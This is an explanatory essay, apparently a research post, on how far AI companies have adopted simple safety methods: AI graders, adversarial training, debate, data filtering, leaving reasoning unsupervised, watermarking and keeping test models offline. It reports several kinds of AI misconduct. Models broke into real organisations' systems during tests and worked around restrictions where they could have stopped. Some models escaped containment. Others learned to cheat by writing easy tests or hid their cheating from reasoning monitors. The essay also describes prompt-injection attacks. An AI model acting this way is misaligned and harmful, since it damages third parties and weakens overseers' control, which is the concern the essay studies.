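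Shah told people not to take the number too seriously. On another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. He later thought the possibility of a sudden takeoff should perhaps add about five percentage points to the risk. His belief about companies was more stable, and others shared it. *Why AI risk might be solved*, his summary of four of the AI Impacts conversations (one of them his own), lists among the main points of agreement that the existing machine-learning community will actually try to fix the problem as evidence of it grows.

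### Getting by with little dignity

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% if the safety community stayed about as small and uninfluential as it was and had no surprising insights. This is a much weaker claim than Shah's, and Karnofsky stressed that he didn't want it to make anyone relax. Like Shah's scenario, his keeps the existing safety community's past work, but it also keeps the people.

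Karnofsky's account is more specific than Shah's about what companies would have to do. Much of it depends on accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding a model so that it has little to gain from deceiving or manipulating the people supervising it. Karnofsky thought companies might invest heavily in this for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. They could use amplification or debate, or have AI systems supervise one another. He imagined training "AI watchdogs" to make the strongest case they could that other systems were dangerous. People would investigate a random sample of the accusations in depth, and training would discourage spurious accusations and encourage important ones. He also thought companies might invest heavily in adversarial training to avoid lawsuits.

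These are the three methods in Shlegeris's forecast, along with commercial reasons to adopt them. But Karnofsky needs more from them than Shlegeris predicted, since asking a chatbot to look over some grades probably wouldn't make reinforcement accurate enough. Karnofsky thought relatively moderate investments might be enough, if we are lucky. He expected society's handling of the problem to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, with fallible methods and some reckless people even at the best companies, though flawed precautions can still prevent harm.

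He later described his approach as a playbook, as opposed to a plan. People need a plan when they are sure to fail without one. A playbook is a collection of things to try, each of which helps a little if it partly succeeds and a lot if it goes well. His had four: alignment research, safety standards, careful AI companies and information security. He expected a careful company to influence the others by example, because copying a practice that already works elsewhere is much easier than inventing one. Standards could spread in a similar way, once enough companies had signed up for a refusal to look odd. (His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which he disclosed in the same essay.)

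By 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he said one way a frontier company could reduce risk was to develop cheap, practical measures that other companies might adopt. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, puts his odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if we remain reckless.

If simple safety methods work, nearly every company could end up using the same ones. Companies wouldn't adopt them unprompted, though, because someone who worries about catastrophe has to make a method cheap before the rest copy it.

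### Where the incentives run out

Commercial incentives can lead a company to adopt a safety method but stop short of the amount needed to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a model's failures will cost its maker $16 million in refunds and lawsuits, and each round of adversarial training costs $1.5 million and halves the failures that remain. The first round saves $8 million, the second $4 million and the third $2 million. A fourth would save only $1 million, so the company stops after three, with failures at an eighth of their original level. Suppose also that preventing a catastrophe requires cutting failures to a thousandth of their original level, which takes ten rounds. The last seven rounds would cost $10.5 million and save the company just under $2 million.

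This company has adopted adversarial training without being persuaded to, and may well use it in every flagship model. The optimistic case therefore makes it quite likely that nearly every company will make some use of methods that pay for themselves. It doesn't show that companies will use all of these methods fully, because this company has no commercial reason to pay for the other seven rounds.

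Shah's other two arguments are reasons a company might do more. An alarming early failure, or fear for their own lives, might convince its leaders that the remaining rounds are worth the money. Both arguments depend on the leaders recognizing the danger in time and being willing to pay for safety that their customers wouldn't miss. In the fairness case, researchers did recognize the problem, and companies kept the systems in use while they worked on it.

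## Why might companies fail to adopt methods that are simple and cheap?

In December 2025 Rohin Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In an interview recorded that month, he told 80,000 Hours that his team had plenty of ideas for making models safer, but that getting them into a model was harder. He was speaking for himself, not Google.

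### A hundred constraints

Gemini, Google's flagship model, is a single set of numerical weights that has to serve every customer. It must follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly and speak many languages, and Shah guessed there are probably a hundred such requirements. Training the model to meet one requirement can make it worse at another. Shah's team sometimes adds safety examples to the later stages of training, finds that the model has got worse at a task that seemed unrelated to safety, and has to drop the examples.

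Even a method that is cheap to run can therefore take a lot of work to introduce, because busy staff have to check it against the other ninety-nine requirements. Shah said the company could make only a few safety changes at a time.

Some changes avoid most of these problems. Engineers can adjust a filter that sits outside the model without touching the weights, and Shah also counted datasets, tests and monitors as fairly easy to adopt. A method that reads the model's internals and connects them to the surrounding software is much harder to adopt, because several teams have to cooperate. Companies would probably reject a long extra step between the model's answer and the user, because it makes people wait. Even a change to the weights needn't damage the model. In August 2025, Anthropic described training a model from scratch without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, such as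 those containing weapons information, while preserving its useful abilities.

By this standard, the three methods in Shlegeris's forecast aren't equally simple. Graders can ask a chatbot for help without anyone redesigning the training, but a company that trains models to debate each other has to change the training and then check how that affects everything else.

Shah thinks safety advocates too often treat companies as adversaries, and would do better to treat them as apathetic. He doesn't mean this literally, since DeepMind has funded an AGI safety team for years without having to. But a company that means well and can make only a few changes looks much like one that doesn't care when seen from outside. He advises outsiders to spell out exactly what the company should do and why it won't hurt anything else the company needs. This implies that a method's chances of adoption depend heavily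 on whether anyone has the time to see it through.

In his summary of the interview, Wiblin writes, "The bottleneck is implementation, not ideas". Shah wanted to hire more people who were happy to do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and he gave software engineering more weight than he had a year or two before. He had made part of this argument in an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, where he said that managers also have to choose the right methods and companies need the practical know-how to apply them.

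At least one former member of the AGI safety team seems less sure that the ideas already exist. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left in late summer 2026 and called for slower AI development. Engels wanted time to find out how aligned current systems are, and said researchers don't yet know how to keep systems aligned when they help build their successors. Shah's point may still hold for the simple methods even if Engels is right about later systems.

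### Methods for problems the company doesn't have yet

For a while, outside researchers published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and took them as evidence that companies were bad at aligning their models. Shah said that Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to worry anyone there. By late 2025 the models were getting close to that level, the company was working on defences, and he said it would definitely use good outside research on them. So a forecast that the company would adopt jailbreak defences could have been wrong one year and right the next, even if the defences hadn't become any cheaper.

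A method from Shah's own team may likewise go unused until the problem it addresses becomes serious. A model learning to write code can cheat in two steps, first writing tests that are too easy and then writing bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the easy tests because they lead to success later. The team's method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), has an overseer grade each step on how promising it looks at the time, so the model gains nothing by preparing a cheat. The basic idea is very old. Shah thought it plausible that companies would use MONA if this kind of cheating became a big problem in long tasks. However, MONA needs a lot more human input and may discourage good moves that the overseer doesn't understand.

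Companies sometimes pass over a cheap method because they prefer another. A model trained on a test might do well by remembering it, so since 2022 people who write tests for AI models have marked them with canary strings, unique runs of characters that let developers find the marked documents and remove them from training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce such a string. Google had decided to search for the test questions themselves, which also catches copies that lack the string. Dave Orr, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind before moving to Anthropic, explained this decision but agreed that it would be better to filter out documents containing the string as well. That extra step is among the cheapest safety practices. Anthropic's case is more puzzling because its public statements strongly imply that it does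 use the strings.

### Had Shah changed his mind?

In 2019, Shah told AI Impacts that researchers would fix safety problems and not just hack around them. He said that case studies or other analysis of how AI researchers handle problems as they arise could change his mind, and he has since observed one large case closely.

In 2025 he still thought catastrophic misalignment was unlikely, and still expected people to notice many of the problems in advance and act on them. The jailbreak story is consistent with this, since the company started work once it thought the danger was real. But he now also thought a company could make only a limited number of fixes at once. That seems like a refinement of the 2019 view, but it should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that a given method will be in a given model by a given date.

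The two interviews are in tension on one point. The easiest fix is a filter, which leaves the faulty model unchanged. That is uncomfortably close to the hacking around that Shah had hoped researchers would avoid. A filter may be enough for a misuse problem, but if the model itself has bad aims, it could delay the real fix. Shah accepted that filters can't solve everything.

### When the advice reverses

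A simple method can also stop being a good idea. Shah gave an example from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted that text to include safety papers and posts from LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work. They thought a model that knew more about alignment would be more help with alignment research.

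By late 2025, he said, opinion was closer to the opposite, and people would rather filter this text out. The text might teach the model about a malicious AI character, which bad training or an unlucky prompt could later bring out. It also describes the precautions developers plan to take, which a misaligned model could use to evade them. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* had already argued that filtering might improve safety a lot with almost no loss of general ability, and described a crude version that would drop LessWrong and a major archive of machine-learning papers.

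The newer advice may not last either. *Alignment Pretraining* trained small models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, then asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. In one, a model designing its successor could build it to pursue the developers' goals or the model's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training. The documents added to the training data covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

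| Pretraining text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added (about 1% of the text) | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. One commenter suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the added documents resembled the test questions, although results on the second set suggest that this doesn't fully explain it. In the *Alignment Pretraining* discussion, a member of the team said they didn't expect to recommend filtering, because models trained on less text about misalignment would understand AI less well and so be less useful for automating alignment research. That use was the original reason for adding such text. Anthropic also had good results from training models on documents about Claude's constitution (its written account of how Claude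 should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. It found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A 2023 prediction that companies would add alignment research to their training data may have been wrong even if the companies were behaving sensibly. A broader prediction, that companies would choose their text about AI with safety in mind, would remain correct through each of these reversals, but it would be harder to score and less useful to a researcher deciding what to work on.

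Reversals in expert opinion also affect the value of promoting a method. Suppose a method is worth 10 units of safety, but there is a 25% chance that experts will rightly turn against it before the forecast's deadline. A company adopts it with probability 90% if it stays advisable and 10% if it doesn't, so the overall chance of adoption is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Guaranteeing adoption improves safety only if the method stays advisable and the company would otherwise neglect it, and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%. The work is therefore worth at most 0.75 units, less any harm from pushing a method that is no longer advisable. Multiplying 10 units by the full 30% chance of non-adoption would give 3 units, which is too high because most of that 30% consists of cases where the company is right not to adopt the method.

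### Habits that take years

A company can choose a method quickly, but its staff may need years to learn to use it carefully. One popular plan for advanced AI is to have today's systems help make the next ones safe, then have those do the same for their successors. At each step, someone has to check whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be prepared to accept that it isn't. Staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the checks, particularly if earlier checks wasted their time. Managers dread telling a team to stop when they have no other work for it, and researchers who object to a halt can take their knowledge to a rival.

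Some organisations do work this carefully. Nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers have very few accidents given how dangerous they are, and researchers call them high-reliability organisations. There aren't many, and it takes a long time to become one. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, attributes a fall in its rate of serious safety events to about eight years of work on its management and culture.

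Training and strict rules may not be enough to make people follow simple safety procedures. At one high-security laboratory that worked with the COVID virus, staff had to take about a month of safety training and pass an exam. According to her spouse, one worker there saw people put off changing filters and batteries when their protective suits signalled that it was time. It seemed fine to wait because nothing bad had happened before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a component that a company can install. In a good safety culture, a junior pilot can overrule a senior pilot when safety demands it, and some kinds of team training help people do that.

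Companies that design chips or self-driving cars may be a better comparison for AI companies than aircraft carriers are. Like AI companies, they build new things in stages, and a bad enough bug can cost them billions. Many of them set up a separate team to find faults, often bigger than the design team, and reward it for finding important ones quickly. A self-driving car company might start in a few districts and in good weather, then expand as test results come in. If AI companies worked this way, they could be careful without first acquiring the culture of a nuclear power station.

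This would probably work best for faults that the company would notice and be harmed by. The argument about habits matters most at the higher levels of adoption. An automatic monitor runs even if nobody believes in it, but somebody still has to read its alerts and have the authority to delay a project because of them.

### All nine companies

As the example of ten companies showed, small doubts about each company add up. The table assumes nine frontier companies that decide independently.

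| Chance for each company | All nine adopt | At least eight adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 93% |
| 90% | 39% | 77% |
| 80% | 13% | 44% |

If "nearly every company" allows one holdout among the nine, lowering each company's chance of adopting a method from 95% to 90% raises the chance that the forecast fails from 7% to 23%. To be 90% confident that all nine will adopt it, a forecaster would need to give each company almost a 99% chance. Shlegeris named three methods, and if each company has a 95% chance of adopting each one, the chance that all nine adopt all three is only 25%.

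Companies don't make these decisions independently. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff, and face some of the same pressure from customers and governments. Orr thinks that companies releasing open models keep up largely by distilling the leaders' models, which means training their own on the leaders' outputs. A follower could pick up some good behaviour this way without adopting the method that produced it. Shah prefers industry-wide standards to measures that one company takes alone because he thinks standards are much more stable. A standard would also make the companies' decisions less independent.

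These links make it more likely that every company uses a method, and also more likely that several don't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a method becomes standard practice and all nine companies use it. Otherwise, each decides separately and has a 75% chance of using it. Each company still has a 95% chance overall, but the chance that all nine use it is about 82%, compared with 63% if they had decided independently. The chance that three or more don't use it also rises, from 0.8% to 8%. Companies that copy each other could also all adopt a practice, such as adding alignment research to training data, shortly before the experts change their minds about it.

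A single holdout matters most if it has the most capable model, or if it publishes its model's weights, which lets anyone run the model without the company's filters. But for some methods, a single adopter could help everyone. Shah said that catching a model in a real attempt to plant a security flaw and escape would change his mind, and he thought many other people's too. A company that monitors its models could provide that evidence for the other eight, if it is willing to publish it.

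## Which simple methods have companies adopted so far?

Most public evidence about adoption comes from documents that companies write about their own models. A system card, published when a model comes out, describes how the company tested the model and usually includes some information about its training. A technical report covers training in more detail. Companies choose what to include in both, so a company may well use a method that its reports never mention. An unmentioned method therefore counts as "not disclosed", and counts as "not used" only if there is positive evidence, such as a report in which the company describes doing the opposite.

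One published description is enough to show that a company used a method in one released model. Showing that it uses the method in every flagship model is harder, because the company has to describe the method again with each release.

### Models grading models

Of the three methods Shlegeris named in April 2022, AI-assisted evaluation has spread furthest. In December 2022, Anthropic published a version called constitutional AI, which it used to train Claude. A model chooses which of two answers better follows a list of principles, and its choices become training data. According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI had copies of GPT-4 check whether answers refused dangerous requests and accepted harmless ones, and the verdicts counted towards the reward in training.

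The table gives one example for each of nine companies, taken from the company's own technical report or launch announcement. Some companies may have started using the method earlier.

| Company | Model | What the AI grader did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Checked answers against rules on what to refuse |
| Anthropic | Claude (2023) | Compared pairs of answers against written principles |
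| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | Voted on its own answers to open-ended questions |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Picked out training examples that were too easy, for removal |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (May 2025) | Scored answers against a reference answer |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Graded answers against set criteria |
| Mistral | Magistral (June 2025) | Not disclosed: the report describes rewards computed by fixed rules |
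| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Compared its own answers against set criteria |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Evaluated answers at scale as a source of reward |

Eight of the nine companies had used some form of the method in a released model by the end of 2025. Meta is the weakest case because choosing training examples differs considerably from grading answers, and a strict resolution criterion would exclude it, leaving seven. The exception is Mistral, whose Magistral model was trained mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Mistral could still be using AI graders in other models.

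OpenAI has also built what Shlegeris pictured, AI systems that help people evaluate. In June 2024 it described CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in ChatGPT's code to the people grading it, and said it was starting to use such models in its grading work. But in most of the table's examples the model gives the grade itself, which is cheaper but removes the person whose judgment the method was supposed to strengthen. A forecast that companies would use AI to evaluate AI comes true either way. The original argument for the method's safety was that a model's help lets people judge work they couldn't judge alone, so it applies only when people are still doing the judging. Many of these grading models are also meant to improve answers in general, with safety as one criterion among several or not a criterion at all.

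Companies use models to check other models' conduct as well as their answers. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests and done harm. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those because there were too many for people to read. An earlier, quicker search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of relevant transcripts, including one with a serious incident.

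The companies' use of AI-assisted evaluation looks much as Shlegeris predicted. Nearly all of them do it, but none of the published examples uses iterated amplification, the ambitious form of the method, or comes close to the method's limit.

### Adversarial training

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is the most detailed published account of adversarial training in a released model. It describes a model used only to attack other models. The attacking model mainly uses prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a web page, an email or a file so that an AI system will read it and obey. For example, an assistant that reads such an email might send its user's private data to a stranger.

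OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a file or the banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a genuine failure. The defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing their assigned task, so they couldn't win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

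GPT-Red was a much better attacker than human testers. Against GPT-5.1, in scenarios it hadn't trained on, it succeeded in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the testers. After practising on a simulation, it also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

Training on GPT-Red's attacks seems to have worked. Only 0.05% of its direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which also failed OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and that attack now worked less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

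This is a much stronger result than in the 2022 experiment with violent stories, where retraining only doubled the time an attacker needed. But the comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5.6's robustness, because the 0.05% figure comes from GPT-Red, the same attacker that helped train it, and a model can become very good at resisting one attacker without resisting others as well. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its use of attacks hidden in images, so GPT-5.6 will have had less training against those.

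Even taken at face value, 0.05% is one successful attack in 2,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who sent 1,400 injections as good as GPT-Red's would have about an even chance of at least one succeeding. That failure rate may be acceptable for an email assistant, but adversarial training was meant to prevent even a single catastrophic failure. It was also aimed at a model's own worst behaviour at least as much as at outsiders tricking the model, while GPT-Red's published results are about outsiders.

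OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3, which meets the third level of adoption (use in all flagship models). The work goes back at least to December 2025, when OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to train automated attackers that looked for weaknesses in its browser agent. By July 2026 the method had also become computationally demanding. GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs (the training that follows pretraining), which the company called an unprecedented amount to use purely for safety. Someone who had predicted only that companies would use simple adversarial training would have underestimated what OpenAI did, at least against attacks that threaten its products.

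Three other companies have described using adversarial training on released models. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described training Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated prompt injections. That November, Anthropic described similar training for Claude Opus 4.5, with attacks planted in simulated web pages. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used automatically generated hostile prompts in Llama 3's safety training. None of the three has claimed to spend on the scale of GPT-Red.

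### Debate

No released model is known to have been trained by debate. A company could have done it without telling anyone, but companies have been quite willing to describe the AI graders they use for evaluation.

Company researchers have studied debate. OpenAI staff proposed it in 2018, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind team published experiments in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones. Debate did better than having a single model argue for an answer it had been assigned. Whether it did better than letting the judge answer the question directly depended on the task. Debate therefore remains at the lowest level of adoption, where it was when Shlegeris made his forecast.

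Some products resemble debate closely enough that predictions about its adoption are hard to score. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, has several AI agents propose scientific hypotheses, argue over them and rank them in a tournament. The agents argue while the system is producing an answer, and models don't have to persuade a human judge to earn reward. GPT-Red has two sides compete during training, and each improves by beating the other, but the winner depends on whether the attack worked, so nobody has to weigh arguments.

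Shlegeris thought that setting one AI system against another was an obvious and easy method, and companies do use it. His forecast came true if he meant any competition between models. He may instead have meant debate before a judge, as Irving and colleagues designed it, and more than four years later there is no public evidence of that in a released model.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

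A company can make a model less useful to criminals by leaving dangerous documents out of its training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024) describes filters for several kinds of harmful material, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reused the weapons filters for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it published in August 2025. Anthropic's filtering experiment from the same month is evidence that the company had studied the method, but not that it had adopted it.

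Filtering training data matters more when a company publishes a model's weights, because it gives up the safeguards outside the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, does this. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking work without any pushback. Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

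Whether that is a large effect depends on the comparison. The model failed 19% of the test's tasks, twice the 9.5% it would have failed without the filter. But without filtering, the score would have risen from the previous model's 33% to 90.5%, and filtering took away 9.5 of those 57.5 percentage points, about a sixth. The filtered new model is still much more useful than the unfiltered old one to someone who wants to break into a computer.

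Hacking may be especially hard to filter out of training data. A model that is good at writing and repairing software can work out a lot about breaking it, and a company can't remove ordinary programming from the data without ruining the product. Specialised knowledge about pathogens is probably easier to leave out, because a model is less likely to be able to reconstruct it from the rest of its training data.

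The example also shows that the levels of adoption don't capture how much filtering a company did. "Filtered the training data" could mean removing a few obvious documents or removing enough that the model loses a large share of an ability. Moonshot has used filtering in a flagship model, so anyone who predicted this would seem to have been right, even though by its own figures the effort was nearer the modest end. A forecast about filtering would be more informative if it specified how far a test score had to fall.

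### Leaving written reasoning alone

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. This is useful only if the reasoning stays informative. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalizing a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to try to preserve this source of evidence.

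Not directly supervising a model's written reasoning is in one way the easiest of all the methods, since a company only has to refrain from doing something. OpenAI said it had not directly supervised the written reasoning of gpt-oss, and it gave similar reasons when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model is one of the few documents that support "not used" rather than "not disclosed". In the last stage of training, DeepSeek judged the harmlessness of the entire response, including the reasoning. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Mistral's report on Magistral describes a similar language reward for both the model's thoughts and its answer. Rewarding consistent language seems much less likely to teach a model to conceal its thoughts than penalizing harmful ones, so R1 departs more clearly from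 the rule.

Both reports came out before the joint appeal of July 2025, and the R1 report also came out before OpenAI's experiment. They don't show that either company ignored the advice, or that its later models follow the same practice.

A model's written reasoning can mislead readers even if nobody has trained against it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests, apparently believing that everything was simulated, as they had repeatedly written. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's statements about its beliefs didn't justify such strong claims about what it actually believed. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whichever way let them continue. Monitoring based on written reasoning would have missed the most serious case for the same reason.

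A company can't easily show outsiders that it hasn't rewarded or penalized a model's reasoning during training, because no product feature reveals this. An engineer could also break the rule by accident when changing how a training task is scored. Any record of this method therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognize AI output. Text watermarks usually work by nudging the model's choice among plausible next words according to a secret key. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can detect that the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

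Google has gone furthest with watermarking. It introduced SynthID for images in August 2023 and extended it to text in the Gemini app in May 2024. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, published in *Nature* that October, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text about equally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, lists strong watermark protection among Google DeepMind's achievements.

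OpenAI also built a text watermark but didn't release it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective given enough text. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it watermarked their text and a rival's didn't. OpenAI said publicly that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the tool might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It has been more willing to mark images, and since February 2024 it has attached information about their origin to those made with ChatGPT, though this information is easy to remove.

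This is one of the clearest recorded cases of a company finishing a simple method and then not deploying it. The method would have counted as studied under any resolution criterion, and a forecaster who heard in 2023 that the tool worked would have had good reason to expect it in ChatGPT.

Smaller companies have been slower to adopt watermarking. In a 2025 study, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Many of these generators run on models that someone else made, so the figure doesn't describe frontier companies. Because the study counted generators rather than images, a few large firms could be marking most of the world's AI images even if most firms mark none.

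Chinese rules have required providers to label AI-generated content since September 2025, including with hidden labels in files. The rules apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so marked output from those companies wouldn't count as unprompted adoption.

### Keeping models under test off the internet

People proposed isolating advanced AI long before such systems existed. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he often heard people suggest keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers, until its developers were convinced it was safe. He disagreed because he thought the AI could persuade its programmers to let it out. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers recommended confining such systems to simulated worlds until people knew whether they were benign.

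Companies have never tried to isolate their products from the internet, since customers pay for features such as browsing the web and reading email. They have adopted only a narrower form of the isolation that was once expected, keeping a model off the internet while somebody tests whether it is dangerous, particularly when the test involves breaking into computers and the company has turned off its usual safeguards.

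In 2026 that practice failed repeatedly. The best-documented incidents are those at Anthropic, which examined four of them in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Claude then gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems.

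The four incidents involved seven test runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have been able to get online. Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August. A gap in a test's isolation can evidently go unnoticed for months, because nothing goes wrong in the great majority of runs.

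In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, having learned more, it also attributed them to two kinds of misalignment: the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model stopped once it realized where it was, but continued in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

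Chalmers proposed a simulation good enough that an AI inside it couldn't affect the real world. By 2026, models had been through so many simulated tests that they were ready to treat the real world as another simulated test, which his proposal doesn't account for.

Newer models behaved better but still not reliably. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

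The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping containment during internal testing. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems during a test, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

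The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The regulatory news service MLex reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) that the institute changed its evaluation protocols as a result.

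Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Afterwards it tightened those environments and set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. It still deliberately gave some tests access to the live internet. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

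This is hard to place on the scale of adoption. Anthropic had meant to isolate the models in those four tests, told them it had, and would presumably have said yes if a forecaster had asked whether it used the method. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous documents has mostly succeeded, but if a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests and isolation works in 99% of them, it still fails in thousands. A forecast about isolation therefore needs to specify how often the method works as well as whether a company uses it.

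### Two scorecards

Two organisations have tried to grade companies' safety practices as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, each in the areas they knew about, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

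| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The highest grade in any area was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also lowered companies' grades for weakening earlier promises to halt development.

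These grades barely cover the seven methods above. Only watermarking has its own indicator. It is one of nine indicators in its area, so if the experts had weighted the nine equally, improving from the worst watermarking mark to the best would have raised a company's overall score by about 0.08. AI-assisted evaluation, debate and data filtering have no indicator at all. A company could adopt every simple method in this section and still get a poor grade, because the index is mostly about testing, governance and planning for extreme risks. Moonshot isn't among the nine companies graded, and the evidence stops before GPT-Red and the first disclosures of the summer's incidents.

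The index also has trouble telling poor practice from poor transparency. The institute acknowledges this and says that it can't verify companies' claims. The four companies that didn't return the survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. They may well be the least careful of the nine, but they also gave the graders less information, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

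GuideLight's grades, published in August 2026, measure disclosure. This avoids presenting a company's silence as evidence of neglect, but it makes the grades a poor guide to which methods companies have adopted. A company could score well by openly reporting that it does very little, and another would get no credit for filtering its training data thoroughly if it didn't disclose this.

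## What happened to the costly measures companies were expected to take?

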